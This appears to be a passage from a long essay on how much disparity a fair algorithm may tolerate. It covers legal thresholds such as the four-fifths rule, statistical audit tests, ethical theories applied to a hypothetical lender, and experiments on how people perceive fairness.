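The statute has not changed. The opinion is neither a court ruling nor legislation, and it binds only the EEOC, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) reports that private claims and claims under state law also survive. US employers are therefore far from facing zero tolerance of unintended disparities. They now have less reason to fear a federal investigation into one, but the people they reject can still sue.

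### Limited tolerance without a limit

The law permits justified disparities, but in discussing the ethical level, Renqiang Luo and colleagues mostly describe ways to detect problems rather than explain what justifies a disparity. For example, they report a study of whether YouTube's moderation is politically biased, which uses one criterion derived from demographic parity and another from equalized odds. The two criteria can give different answers if one side posts more hate speech than the other. Choosing between them would take an ethical argument, which the survey does not give.

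The closest the survey comes to a standard is a remark that developers should keep their algorithms objective and support "both sides of the competition". This is hard to apply even to the survey's own examples. When two firms' pricing algorithms collude, both competitors benefit, but customers pay higher prices. MediaRank, a ranking system, found that the highest-ranked news sources in four English-speaking countries disproportionately supported left-wing parties. The remark does not help decide whether that result is unfair, or how much imbalance would be acceptable.

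Pricing is not clearly an ethical matter outside the law either, since Renqiang Luo and colleagues themselves describe it as a new frontier in competition policy and antitrust regulation.

The survey acknowledges that ethical rules for different fields still need to be defined. It gives lending as an example, where it says ethical rules protect loan applicants' location data. Such a rule would restrict what the lender may use, but it would not limit the gap in approvals that results from everything else. The survey calls ethical tolerance limited but does not derive a limit, which would require a theory of what makes a disparity wrong.

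### Personal tolerance without people

Like other surveys, this one offers little evidence about people's perceptions, even at the personal level. Most of its discussion of that level covers techniques for recommender systems, such as generating more varied suggestions, correcting for people's habit of clicking on the top result, or promoting items that few people have seen. Researchers test these mainly on records of clicks and ratings. A click shows which item somebody chose from a list, but not whether they thought the list was fair or how much bias they would accept.

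Even the studies with human participants mostly measure something other than personal tolerance. In one, 48% of 174 Americans got their news overwhelmingly from left-leaning sources, and 5% from right-leaning ones. These figures describe what the participants saw, and they may have been happy with it. The survey also suggests that women might care more about fairness than men, but it doesn't measure whether they do.

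The most relevant study appears at the legal level. Otterbacher and colleagues asked crowdworkers about bias in image-search results and found that people with sexist beliefs were less likely to notice and report gender discrimination. This complicates the idea of flexible personal tolerance, because someone may seem to tolerate a bias when they have not noticed it or when they share it, and neither is a good reason to leave it in place.

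It also matters whose tolerance counts. A shopper might be content to see only popular products, but merchants whose goods never appear lose sales. Renqiang Luo and colleagues mention these merchants, yet for future research they propose tailoring algorithms to individual users. That could work for film recommendations but not for a lender, which has to apply one policy to both Hanna, who accepts the gap, and Dele, who takes it for prejudice.

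### The four-fifths rule and the ten-point gap

The best-known numerical threshold for auditors comes from guidelines that US agencies are now abandoning. Four federal agencies adopted the guidelines in 1978, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*. Under their four-fifths rule, a selection rate below 80% of the favoured group's rate is evidence of disparate impact. If an employer hires 60% of the men who apply, it would need to hire at least 48% of the women who apply to satisfy the rule.

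The rule does not set a firm boundary between lawful and unlawful hiring. Under Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers employment, the EEOC can issue binding regulations only on procedure, record-keeping and reporting. Regoli and colleagues say people also often overlook the caveats the commission attached to the rule. A ratio above 80% may still show an adverse impact if the difference is "significant in both statistical and practical terms", and a ratio below 80% may mean little in a small sample. A firm that hires three of five men and two of five women has a ratio of 67%, but hiring one more woman would raise it to 100%.

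Another common threshold is a difference of 10%. Regoli and colleagues use it as their example when they ask whether a gap in acceptance rates is fair enough, and Tang and colleagues set a tolerance of 0.1 in a figure that compares their tests. Neither paper gives a reason for the number. A "10% difference" is also ambiguous. If the lender approves 60% of men, it would approve 50% of women if the gap is ten percentage points, but 54% if the women's rate is 10% lower than the men's.

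Whether a gap is acceptable can depend on whether it is measured as a ratio or a difference. The table compares the hypothetical lender with two other invented lenders and with real figures for graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973. The last column shows the lower rejection rate divided by the higher one.

| | Approval rates | Difference | Ratio of approvals | Ratio of rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
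| Hypothetical lender | 60% and 51% | 9 points | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Strict lender | 10% and 7% | 3 points | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| Generous lender | 90% and 75% | 15 points | 0.83 | 0.40 |
| Berkeley, 1973 | 44% and 30% | 14 points | 0.68 | 0.80 |

The strict lender easily meets a ten-point limit but fails the four-fifths rule. The generous lender does the opposite. The difference in approval rates is a better guide to how many people lose out. Per 1,000 applicants in the worse-off group, the gap means 30 fewer approvals at the strict lender and 150 fewer at the generous lender. The ratio is a better guide to how much a person's chances suffer. Someone in the worse-off group is 30% less likely than someone in the better-off group to get a loan from the strict lender, and about 17% less likely to get one from the generous lender.

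The ratio also depends on whether one counts approvals or rejections. The generous lender rejects 25% of one group and 10% of the other, so people in the first group are two and a half times as likely to be rejected. The difference is 15 percentage points either way. Someone who wants a lender to look fair can often choose a measure that makes it look fair.

Berkeley's figures fail both conventions, since its six largest departments together admitted 44% of men and 30% of women. But four of the six admitted women at a higher rate than men. More women had applied to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex. A limit applied to the university as a whole would therefore give a different result from one applied to each department. Regoli and colleagues add that the departmental figures do not show that the overall gap was fair, because someone would still have to ask why women applied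 to the more competitive departments.

### Standard deviations and toolkit settings

Courts have also used statistical tests. In *Castaneda v. Partida*, a case about jury selection, the US Supreme Court compared the number of people chosen from a group with the number expected if group membership made no difference. It treated a gap of more than "two or three standard deviations" as suspicious. A standard deviation here measures how much the number would typically vary by chance.

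Half of the hypothetical lender's 2,000 applicants come from group B, so one would expect half of its 1,110 approvals, or 555, to go to them. The actual figure is 510. With the binomial distribution that the court used, one standard deviation is

√(1,110 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 16.7

The shortfall of 45 is therefore 2.7 standard deviations. The lender fails if the limit is two and passes if it is three. (The binomial formula suits jurors drawn from a large population. A test that compares the two approval rates directly puts the same gap at about four standard deviations.)

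These tests measure how hard it is to explain a gap by chance, which depends on the number of applicants as well as the size of the gap. With a tenth as many applicants and the same approval rates, the lender would be only 0.9 standard deviations from the expected figure. A lender that had 200,000 applicants in each group and approved 60% of one and 59% of the other would be about four standard deviations away. Few people would consider its one-point gap worse than a nine-point gap.

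Software for fairness audits needs a limit too. Venugopal, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating Fairness in AI Radiology*, describe how one toolkit, Aequitas, handles it. The toolkit divides a group's rate by that of a reference group and compares the result with a number called the disparity intolerance, written τ (tau). The two groups count as equal if

τ ≤ ratio ≤ 1/τ

The hypothetical lender passes when τ is 0.8, which gives an accepted range of 0.8 to 1.25, but fails when τ is 0.9. Venugopal and colleagues explain what τ does but don't specify a default or recommend a value.

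The choice of reference group can matter as much. If a lender approves 50%, 60% and 70% of three groups and uses the 60% group as the reference, the other two have ratios of 0.83 and 1.17, and both pass at 0.8. If it uses the 70% group as the reference, the 50% group has a ratio of 0.71 and fails.

Such a limit is easier to judge when converted into numbers of people. Venugopal and colleagues imagine an AI system that screens the chest X-rays of students applying for Australian visas and wrongly flags 4% of those who don't have tuberculosis. India accounts for 110,000 of the applicants, so about 4,400 healthy Indian students would get a false alarm. They then suppose that the error rate is 1.5 times as high for Indians, which would raise the number to about 6,600. A τ of 0.8 would rule out that ratio but allow one of 1.25, which would mean about 1,100 more false alarms for Indian students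 than at the 4% rate. Whether this is tolerable presumably depends on whether a false alarm means another X-ray or a refused visa, which τ doesn't reflect.

### The threshold problem

A fairness metric produces a number on a continuous scale, but a developer has to decide whether or not to raise a warning. Regoli and colleagues call this the threshold problem. They ask on what grounds anyone should decide how small a disparity is fair enough, and they leave the question open.

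They consider it a question for society, one that developers cannot settle by technical means. Earlier researchers got stuck on it too. After the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, they spent a decade devising statistical measures of fairness for educational and employment tests, and also found that the measures conflicted. By the late 1970s the work had mostly stopped. Regoli and colleagues think this was partly because nobody could agree on the standards for unfair discrimination or the principles behind them.

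Setting the limit at zero would not avoid the problem, because no two groups in real data have exactly the same approval rate. Either every system would fail, or the decision would fall to a significance test, with the drawbacks described above. A small tolerance can also make conflicting metrics easier to reconcile. Regoli and colleagues cite Bell and colleagues' finding that a system may be able to nearly satisfy several metrics at once, even though it cannot satisfy them all perfectly. Deciding how close is close enough again means choosing a threshold, and some researchers have asked members of the public what it should be.

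### An audit test that takes the limit as given

In their October 2026 paper on auditing, Tang and colleagues show what statistics can do once somebody has chosen a limit. Write ε for the true disparity and ε₀ (epsilon-zero) for the largest one that the auditor will tolerate. Their tests compare two hypotheses:

H₀: 0 ≤ ε ≤ ε₀
H₁: ε > ε₀

This test checks whether the disparity exceeds the tolerance. An ordinary test checks whether the disparity is exactly zero, so with enough data it will flag a trivial gap. The auditor must also decide in advance which direction of disparity counts as adverse.

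To certify a violation, the auditor calculates how well the data fit each possible value of the disparity, a quantity called the likelihood, L(ε). The test statistic compares the best fit among tolerable values with the best fit among all values from zero upwards:

T = −2 log [ max L(ε) for 0 ≤ ε ≤ ε₀ / max L(ε) for ε ≥ 0 ]

If the observed disparity is within the tolerance ε₀, the two best fits are the same and T is zero. As the observed disparity rises above ε₀, the best tolerable value fits the data worse and T grows. At the usual 5% error rate, the auditor declares a violation when T exceeds about 2.71.

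This cut-off protects the system's owner from false accusations. If the true disparity is exactly at the limit, a large audit will wrongly certify a violation 5% of the time, and the chance shrinks towards zero if the disparity is below the limit. The screening tests are for auditors who fear missing a violation, and they raise more false alarms. In simulated audits of 26 groups, all exactly at the limit, the certification test wrongly flagged at least one group in 5% of audits, while the most sensitive screening test did so in 90%.

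The certification test also produces a lower bound, the smallest disparity that is still plausible given the data. An auditor can certify a violation if the lower bound is above ε₀. A lower bound at or below ε₀ does not show that the system complies, because there may be too little data to tell. For the hypothetical lender's 9-point gap, a standard calculation gives a lower bound of about 5.4 points and an upper bound of about 12.6. An auditor could therefore certify a violation of a 5-point limit, but with a 10-point limit could certify neither a violation nor compliance.

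Tang and colleagues apply their method to COMPAS risk scores, comparing reoffending rates among 2,174 black and white defendants with scores of 5 or more out of 10. The rate was higher among black defendants, and the lower bound on the difference was 2.51 percentage points at the 90% confidence level. The test certifies a violation when the tolerance ε₀ is 0.01, or one percentage point, but not when it is 0.03. The paper gives no reason for either value, and uses both to show that the same disparity can lead to different conclusions.

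Even the choice of statistical method could change the result. Tang and colleagues report that an earlier audit of the same data, by Cherian and Candès, gave a lower bound of 1.87 points. An auditor with a tolerance of two points would therefore certify a violation using Tang and colleagues' method but not using the earlier one.

It is also unclear which group this violation wrongs. A high-risk label was more often correct for black defendants than for white ones, so white defendants have the stronger complaint on this metric, but black defendants did worse on the error rate that ProPublica reported. An auditor must choose the metric and which direction counts as adverse before testing, and both choices affect who appears to be the victim.

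Much larger disparities appear in smaller groups. Among white women under 25 with a high-risk label, the share who reoffended was at least 15.42 percentage points below the average for everyone with that label, again at the 90% level. This would exceed every tolerance the paper mentions except the 0.25 used in its simulations, which the paper also doesn't justify.

Tang and colleagues leave the choice of ε₀ to the context, citing a 2024 work by Luo and colleagues. That work is apparently the tolerance survey, which does not contain a number either.

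## How ethical theories judge a disparity

An ethical norm is a standard, backed by reasons, for when unequal treatment or outcomes are justified, regardless of what people think. Applying most of these norms requires facts about the hypothetical lender that its approval figures don't contain. Often the crucial fact is why the repayment rates behind the 9-point gap differ (70% in group A and 52% in group B).

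The disparity could have either of two explanations. In the prejudice case, employers pay people in group B less for the same work, so more of them would struggle to repay. In the borrowing case, both groups have the same upbringing, schooling and pay, but more people in group B chose to borrow heavily for cars and holidays. The lender's approvals and errors are the same in both cases, and so are its scores on demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity.

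### Desert and merit

According to desert theories, people should get what they deserve. If people deserve a loan when they are able and willing to repay it, the gap is acceptable in both cases, because the lender approves 75% of good payers in each group, but refusing the other 25% is unjust. In *Equality or Priority?*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1995) calls this kind of justice non-comparative, because what a person deserves depends only on facts about that person. A lender that refused everyone would therefore wrong all 1,220 good payers, even though both groups would have the same approval rate.

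Someone who ties desert to effort will judge the prejudice case differently, because a person in group B can work as hard as someone in group A but earn less and be denied the loan as a result. So a desert theorist has to decide what makes someone deserve a loan before judging the gap.

### Luck egalitarianism

Luck egalitarians, such as Larry Temkin in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, hold that it is bad, because unfair, for some people to be worse off than others through no fault or choice of their own. They distinguish brute luck, which people could not have chosen or foreseen, from option luck, which follows from their choices. On this view, the gap is unjust in the prejudice case, because a biased employer is bad brute luck, but seems fair in the borrowing case, because heavy borrowing is a choice.

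The economist John Roemer complicates the second verdict. He would measure people's effort by their rank within their own group, because no individual is responsible for how the group as a whole behaves. *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with four job applicants. Alice and Bob both have five years of education, Anna has three and Ben has seven. Alice ranks first among the women and Ben among the men, so these two should have the same prospects. Bob ranks second among the men, so he may get a worse job than Alice even though they have the same education.

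If applicants at the same rank in each group had the same chance of approval, the two groups' overall approval rates would be equal. Under Roemer's approach, the whole 9-point gap would therefore be unfair, even in the borrowing case. So two luck egalitarians can agree that choices justify inequality but disagree about whether any of the gap is unfair.

### Rawls's principles

John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971) contains two principles that are relevant to the gap. Heidari and colleagues summarise one of them, fair equality of opportunity, as requiring that people with the same talent and the same willingness to use it have the same prospects of desirable positions, whatever their social background. The employers in the prejudice case violate this principle, and the lender then passes the harm on, for instance to people who need credit to train for a better job. In the borrowing case,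 nobody violates the principle.

The difference principle, in wording that Temkin quotes, requires inequalities to "maximize, or at least contribute to" the long-term prospects of society's least fortunate group. The test is therefore whether a credit system that permits such gaps serves that group better than the alternatives would, whatever caused the gap. The gap might be just, and so might a much larger one, if closing it made loans more expensive for the poorest borrowers. It probably wouldn't be just if lenders could pay to close it out of their profits. The least fortunate may also be people too poor to apply for a loan, who appear in neither group's figures.

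Rawls wrote these principles for a society's main institutions, so they apply more directly to the regulation of credit than to one lender's model.

### Priority for the worse off

Parfit describes an alternative to valuing equality, which he calls the Priority View: "Benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are." The comparison with others is irrelevant. People at high altitude find it hard to breathe, he points out, and they would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down. A prioritarian therefore cares how badly off the applicants are and what a loan would do for them, and the cause of the gap matters only as a clue to this. Reckless borrowers can be as badly off as underpaid workers. (Parfit sets questions of desert aside.)

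Suppose the lender closes the gap by approving 90 more people in group B, picked at random from the 490 it had refused. About 24 of them would repay and 66 would default. If defaulting leaves a borrower worse off than being refused, the extra loans help group B overall only if each successful borrower gains nearly 2.8 times as much as each defaulter loses. Better predictions of who would repay would lower the required ratio. A prioritarian would raise it if the defaulters were poorer, because their losses would count for more.

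It also matters whether "worse off" refers to the present or to a whole life, because a trainee doctor with large debts may be poor only for now.

### Relational equality

In *What Is the Point of Equality?*, Elizabeth Anderson (1999) argues that luck egalitarians have mistaken the aim of egalitarianism. Egalitarian movements fought hierarchies of caste, race and sex, and she wants a society in which nobody dominates or demeans anyone else. She also objects that judging how far people are responsible for their misfortunes is intrusive and gives them a reason to present themselves as helpless. A lender that followed luck egalitarianism closely would have to ask its applicants why they were in debt.

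Anderson counts firms that serve or hire the general public as part of civil society. If such firms discriminate against people because of their group's social identity, those people are second-class citizens even if they have full political rights. By this standard, the employers in the prejudice case act wrongly. It is less clear whether the lender does, since it responds to low income and may never consider group membership.

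In the borrowing case she would have little reason to object to the gap itself. But she would still insist that everyone, including people who have squandered their money, has lasting access to enough to function as an equal citizen. How much is enough varies from person to person. Someone who cannot walk may need a specially adapted van, but nobody needs a holiday in Tahiti to function as an equal citizen. Citizens collectively owe one another this access, so the duty need not fall on a lender.

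Some causes fit neither case. Suppose group B is women, and they earn less because more of them look after children. Anderson accuses luck egalitarians of treating such care as an expensive taste that women have chosen. She argues that carers raise the next generation of workers and free other people to earn, so nobody could justify to them an arrangement that leaves them dependent on a wage earner's goodwill. A gap in credit that deepened this dependence would be unjust on her view, even though the women had chosen to stay at home.

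### What a person could reasonably reject

T. M. Scanlon judges whether an act is right or wrong by whether it can be justified to each person. Under his 1998 formula, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an act is wrong if it breaks principles that no one could reasonably reject as a basis for "informed, unforced, general agreement". To apply the formula, one compares the strongest objections that individuals could make to each possible principle. These objections must rest on reasons that anyone in the objector's position would have, such as poverty or a loss of control, not on personal taste.

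A reliable payer on low pay could object to the principle that lenders may judge people by income alone, on the grounds that the lender would have approved the loan if it had looked at a record of rent payments. The applicant could reasonably reject the principle if checking the record costs a few pounds, because the lender's objection to checking is then weak, but probably not if it costs more than the loan would earn. The complaint is stronger in the prejudice case, where applicants had no chance to avoid their low pay, than in the borrowing case, where they could have avoided their debts.

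The 9-point gap is not itself part of anyone's complaint. A reliable payer in group A whom the lender refuses for low income can make much the same objection. Piotr, whose file records the wrong income, has a strong complaint whichever group he belongs to, because letting applicants correct errors would cost the lender little.

Reasonable rejection also differs from actual rejection, so neither Dele's belief that the lender is prejudiced nor Hanna's acceptance determines whether the lender's principle is right or wrong. Such reactions may still deserve some weight for other reasons.

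### The moral assumptions behind the metrics

Choosing a metric already involves taking a side in some of these disputes. Heidari and colleagues show this by separating the benefit a person merits, M, from the benefit the person receives, R. Merit here covers everything for which we may hold people accountable. A person's advantage is the difference:

U = R − M

In their Rawlsian version of equality of opportunity, people with the same merit must have the same chance of each level of advantage, whatever their group:

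P(U ≤ u | M = m, G = A) = P(U ≤ u | M = m, G = B)

The luck egalitarian version replaces merit with a person's merit rank within their group, as Roemer proposed. Several metrics are then special cases, depending on the choice of M and R.

| Metric | What a person merits | What a person receives | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | The same for everyone | The decision | Rawlsian |
| Equalized odds | Approval for those who would repay | The decision | Rawlsian |
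| Equal accuracy | The same for everyone | A correct or mistaken decision | Rawlsian |
| Predictive value parity | Whatever the model predicts | Actual repayment or default | Luck egalitarian |

The mapping is useful because it exposes assumptions that are easy to dispute. Equalized odds counts as Rawlsian only if merit does not depend on group membership. That assumption is plausible in the borrowing case, but in the prejudice case group membership affects who can repay, so the lender's perfect score no longer shows that it treats equally deserving people alike. Heidari and colleagues themselves warn that past injustice may have tainted the outcomes in the data.

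Demographic parity requires assuming that everyone merits a loan equally, including people who would default. Equal accuracy treats an unmerited loan and an unmerited refusal as the same kind of error. The lender satisfies equal accuracy, since 25% of its decisions are wrong in each group.

Predictive value parity is stranger, because under it people are accountable for the model's prediction. Heidari and colleagues defend this for some settings by comparing it with drink-driving laws, which punish drivers for the risk they take even though only some of them crash. This accountability is harder to defend in Piotr's case, because he would be accountable for a clerical error in his file.

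Heidari and colleagues also argue that the conflict between equalized odds and predictive value parity is often less troubling than it looks, because usually at most one of them rests on acceptable assumptions in a given setting. This argument helps only once people agree on what applicants are accountable for. They leave that question to stakeholders and experts, and note Roemer's suggestion that societies decide it democratically.

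### Parity that helps nobody

The lender could also reach demographic parity by refusing 90 more people in group A, which would lower that group's approval rate to 51%. Nobody in group B would gain a loan. If the lender picked these 90 people at random from those it had approved, about 79 of them would have repaid. Its approval rate for good payers in group A would fall to 64%, compared with 75% in group B, so it would no longer satisfy equal opportunity.

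Parfit uses cases like this against the view that inequality is bad in itself. Anyone who holds that view must accept that the change is in one way an improvement. They must also accept that blinding everyone who can see would be in one way good, even if it did nothing for people who are already blind. Parfit calls this the Levelling Down Objection and says many people find the implication absurd.

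Egalitarians can answer that they value other things too, and so would oppose levelling down overall. Parfit (2012) replies that their theory can still be wrong about which facts make an outcome better. The philosopher Richard Arneson (2014) makes the related complaint that if we could improve someone's situation without making anybody else worse off, telling that person it would increase inequality does not justify refusing. Any of the 90 rejected applicants could make the same complaint to the lender.

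Temkin accepts the implication but disputes the assumption behind the objection, that nothing can be worse in any respect unless it is worse for someone. He thinks we already reject this assumption when we think about justice. A world in which decent people live well and thugs live badly is more just than one in which everyone has a great life, even though it is better for nobody. Prioritarians cannot easily rely on the assumption either, since they think the same benefit improves the world more when it goes to someone worse off. Temkin still would not blind anyone, because he thinks equality is only one of the things that matter.

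I think this makes the egalitarian's position consistent, but it gives the lender very little reason to refuse the 90 applicants. Egalitarians can also avoid the objection by caring about injustice instead of inequality as such. Parfit suggests they could say that worse-off people have a claim to be raised to the level of others, but no claim that others be brought down to theirs.

Making group A worse off is levelling down only if no one benefits. If the lender had money for only 1,110 loans, it could move 45 of them from group A to group B and approve 555 people in each. This would not be levelling down, because group B would benefit.

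### Levelling down by software

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* that many mitigation methods level down by default. Demographic parity does not specify which approval rate the groups should share, and developers usually choose the most accurate model whose rates are close enough to equal. The way to equalize the rates with the least loss of accuracy is to change the model's least confident decisions in both groups, so some borderline applicants in the worse-off group gain approval and some in the better-off group lose it.

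Mittelstadt and colleagues ran example code from two popular toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. In both, the fairness method raised the worse-off group's results and lowered the better-off group's. They also cite computer vision research in which most fairness methods made the system miss more true cases in every group. Developers can overlook such losses if they report only the difference between groups.

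Mittelstadt and colleagues imagine a system that misses more future lung cancers among black patients than among white ones. Its developers first improve detection for black patients as far as they can without an unacceptable loss of accuracy. A method that requires parity could then close the remaining gap by missing more cancers among white patients.

Levelling down can also hurt the group it is supposed to help. When a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed them all, and the US Supreme Court upheld the closure. Black and white residents were equally left without public pools, but the city had shown that it would rather lose the pools than share them. Anderson is concerned with this kind of harm.

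Mittelstadt and colleagues allow exceptions, such as when Benton County in Oregon suspended all marriage licences during a dispute over same-sex marriage, as a temporary step towards extending marriage to everyone. But they find that people who use fairness methods rarely offer such a justification.

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rates for each group instead. A minimum approval rate of 60% would give group B another 90 loans without changing group A's approvals. On the Adult dataset, their method raised women's rate of favourable predictions to match men's without lowering men's, with some loss of accuracy. The argument works better for cancer screening than for lending, since a missed cancer is nearly always bad for the patient, whereas a loan can harm a borrower who defaults. Someone must also choose the minimum, a decision they leave to local discussion.

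### Why no theory supplies a threshold

| Theory | Further facts needed | Prejudice case | Borrowing case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desert, based on repayment | Who would repay | Gap acceptable, errors unjust | Same |
| Desert, based on effort | How hard people worked | Unjust | Acceptable |
| Luck egalitarianism | What people chose | Unjust | Acceptable, but unjust if effort is ranked within groups |
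| Fair equality of opportunity | Whether equal talent and ambition had equal prospects | Unjust at its source | Acceptable |
| Difference principle | Effects on the least fortunate | Depends on effects | Same |
| Priority View | How well off people are and what loans do for them | Depends on effects | Same |
| Relational equality | Whether there is a hierarchy and who lacks enough | Unjust at its source | Acceptable if everyone has enough |
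| Reasonable rejection | Individual burdens and the cost of alternatives | Stronger complaint | Weaker complaint |

Several theories condemn a disparity that prejudice has caused, though this does not settle whether the employers, the state or the lender should correct it. Even more theories support finding more of the good payers whom the lender wrongly refuses in group B, if it can do so cheaply and without harming anyone else. The theories disagree about disparities that arise from choices, especially choices that other people depend on, such as caring for children. They also disagree about bad luck. If a flood had ruined group B's finances, a luck egalitarian would object to the resulting inequality, while Anderson would want enough relief to restore the victims' standing as equal citizens.

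Some of these theories could yield a fairness threshold, but only for a particular case. Suppose researchers established that prejudice accounts for six of the nine points and free choice for three. A luck egalitarian who does not rank effort within groups would then accept a gap of three points. At another lender with the same gap but different causes, the acceptable gap might be zero or nine points. Under theories concerned with effects, the threshold would also depend on the stakes, since a gap in approvals for store cards does less damage than an equal gap in access to life-saving treatment.

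Even with complete facts, we might not arrive at a number. Parfit asks people who value both equality and total benefit to compare two societies. In one, everyone's wellbeing is 150. In the other, half the people are at 200 and half are at some lower level, N. He asks how low N must be before the equal society is better. He thinks this may be hard to answer when N is between about 120 and 150, and that people who hold both values have "no principled way" to weigh one against the other.

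## Experiments on how people judge algorithmic fairness

Ethical theories rarely produce a number, but people still judge unequal outcomes, and since the late 2010s researchers have studied what influences those judgements. They often use vignette experiments, in which participants judge descriptions of cases whose details vary at random. An interviewer can find out why Hanna accepts the lender's 9-point gap and Dele doesn't, while an experimenter can measure how much changing one detail, such as whether the applicant got the loan, shifts people's ratings on average.

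### Which criteria people favour

Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, made an early attempt to find the fairness metric that best matches ordinary people's judgements. They paid crowdworkers, 100 per scenario, to consider software that predicts either reoffending or skin cancer. Each test showed ten invented people, labelled by race and sex, with the true outcome for each and the predictions of two equally accurate algorithms. Participants picked the algorithm they thought more discriminatory and explained their choice.

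Nobody took more than 20 tests. A program picked each one in light of the person's earlier answers, because with randomly picked tests it would have needed at least 600 to tell which standard someone was following. It considered four standards:

- demographic parity
- equal error rates
- equal false negative rates, meaning the share of reoffenders or cancer patients whom the algorithm misses
- equal false discovery rates, meaning the share of its positive predictions that are wrong

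Demographic parity matched the choices of 80% of participants in the crime scenario and 73% in the cancer scenario. Each of the other three standards matched at most 4% in either scenario, and the remaining participants' choices matched none of the four. The researchers had instead predicted, in a preregistration, that people would favour equal false positive and false negative rates for crime and equal accuracy for cancer.

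Pessach and Shmueli guessed that users like demographic parity because the alternatives are hard to grasp. Srivastava and colleagues came close to testing this in a smaller version of their experiment, which displayed the value of every metric so that participants didn't have to work anything out. Demographic parity still fitted 17 of 20 people in the crime scenario, and only 9 of 20 in the cancer scenario. Their paper treats both results as support for demographic parity, but 9 of 20 is less than half, so difficulty may well explain part of the original cancer result.

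The wording may have mattered too. The word "discriminatory" draws attention to who gets the bad label, which participants can see without looking at the true outcomes. One participant explained a choice by writing, "It expected only black females to reoffend."

In a separate survey, Srivastava and colleagues asked people to choose among three algorithms that differed in accuracy and equality. The first was right for 89% of women and 99% of men, the second for 90% and 92%, and the third for 86% of both. Participants put more weight on accuracy when a mistake could shorten a patient's life than when it could only mean a worse bout of flu, and more when the predictions determined jail time than when they determined bail. But the third algorithm is less accurate than the first for both women and men. People who rejected it may have objected to levelling down, and might still have cared a good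 deal about equality that helped somebody.

People seem to prefer a different rule when they can divide what is at stake. In a 2019 experiment led by Nripsuta Saxena, participants judged three ways to divide loan money between candidates with different repayment rates: equally, in proportion to the repayment rates, or all to the candidate with the best rate. They found the proportional split fairest, and a later study with the same scenarios had the same result, according to *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Starke, Baleis and colleagues, 2021), a review of 39 studies. A lender that must approve or refuse each applicant can't divide the money this way.

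In 2020, Galen Harrison and colleagues asked people to compare pairs of imperfect models for use in criminal justice. Starke and colleagues report that participants preferred a model with equal false positive rates to one with equal accuracy. A false positive here means giving a high-risk label to someone who would not have reoffended. ProPublica's journalists had complained about this error in COMPAS.

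Demographic parity did better in the 2019 study than in the 2020 one, but the two studies compared different sets of fairness standards. The four standards in the main experiment by Srivastava and colleagues did not include equal false positive rates. When the team removed demographic parity and added other metrics, including equal false positive rates, most participants no longer clearly fitted any of the metrics tested.

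Sasaki, Tokuno and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger survey, with 1,000 people in each of China, France, Japan and the United States. Respondents read explanations of four metrics and chose the most appropriate one for hiring, for an employee award and for a student art prize. The metrics were demographic parity, equal opportunity, equalized odds and quantitative parity, which requires selecting the same number of people from each group, however many apply. If the hypothetical lender had 1,000 applicants from one group and 200 from the other, quantitative parity would require it to approve equal numbers from each.

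The researchers analysed only the 1,533 people who got at least half of the comprehension questions right. Respondents most often chose quantitative parity in France, equal opportunity in Japan and the United States, and equalized odds in China, although the choice in China varied with the scenario. Country mattered more than gender or religion. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that the French preference reflects familiarity with policies that aim for balanced numbers in employment, but they acknowledge that quantitative parity is the easiest metric to understand and that it came first in the list.

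Between 30% and 40% of respondents in each country chose the same metric for all three scenarios. If they had picked at random from four metrics, only about 6% would have done so. This suggests that many respondents had a stable preference, even if only for the simplest definition. In the art prize scenario, the two groups were students with and without artist parents. Many respondents in Japan chose "Other" for this scenario, apparently because they thought a prize shouldn't take parents into account at all.

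### When people accept unequal accuracy

These studies all tested which quantity people think should be equal. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) asked whether people want equality at all once they know that the groups differ. A metric can differ between groups simply because one group has a different base rate or is harder to predict, a problem that statisticians call infra-marginality. The hypothetical lender has this problem because its approval rates differ as a result of different repayment rates.

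Participants imagined a hospital that uses AI to detect cancer in patients of two races, called A and B. In one question, a model trained only on Race A was 88% accurate, one trained only on Race B was 78% accurate, and Race A had three times as much training data. Participants then rated three possible final systems from 1 (most unfair) to 7 (most fair).

| Final system | Accuracy for Race A | Accuracy for Race B |
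|---|---|---|
| Levelled up | 88% | 88% |
| Averaged | 83% | 83% |
| Gap preserved | 88% | 78% |

The survey's 28 such questions combined seven sets of facts about accuracy with four about the amount of data. In some questions, the separate models were equally accurate, and in others participants learned nothing about them.

When the separate models were equally accurate, participants rated equal final systems as fairer than an unequal one. When they had no information about the separate models, they preferred the levelled-up system to both alternatives. But when the separate models differed by ten points, the system that preserved the gap got the highest average rating. Its lead over the averaged system was clear, but the evidence for its lead over the levelled-up system was weaker. The p-values were below 0.1 in three of four comparisons, and the usual threshold is 0.05.

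Even a tie would be surprising, because the levelled-up system gives patients of Race B ten more points of accuracy without lowering accuracy for Race A. It is hard to think of an ethical theory that would prefer the gap. Tong and colleagues suggest that participants used the separate models as a reference point and judged any departure from it. Some participants may also have doubted that the levelled-up system was realistic. Most of them knew some machine learning, and the question included no explanation of how the hospital had raised accuracy for Race B from 78% to 88%.

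The amount of data seems to have affected what participants thought caused the gap. When Race A had higher accuracy and three or 20 times as much data, the three systems got similar ratings. When Race A had lower accuracy despite having more data, participants rated the system that preserved the gap significantly higher in three of four comparisons. Tong and colleagues infer that participants attributed the first kind of gap to poor data collection and the second to cancers that are harder to detect. This is plausible, but the system that preserved the gap had the highest average rating in both situations, and the inference depends on the difference being significant in one and not in the other.

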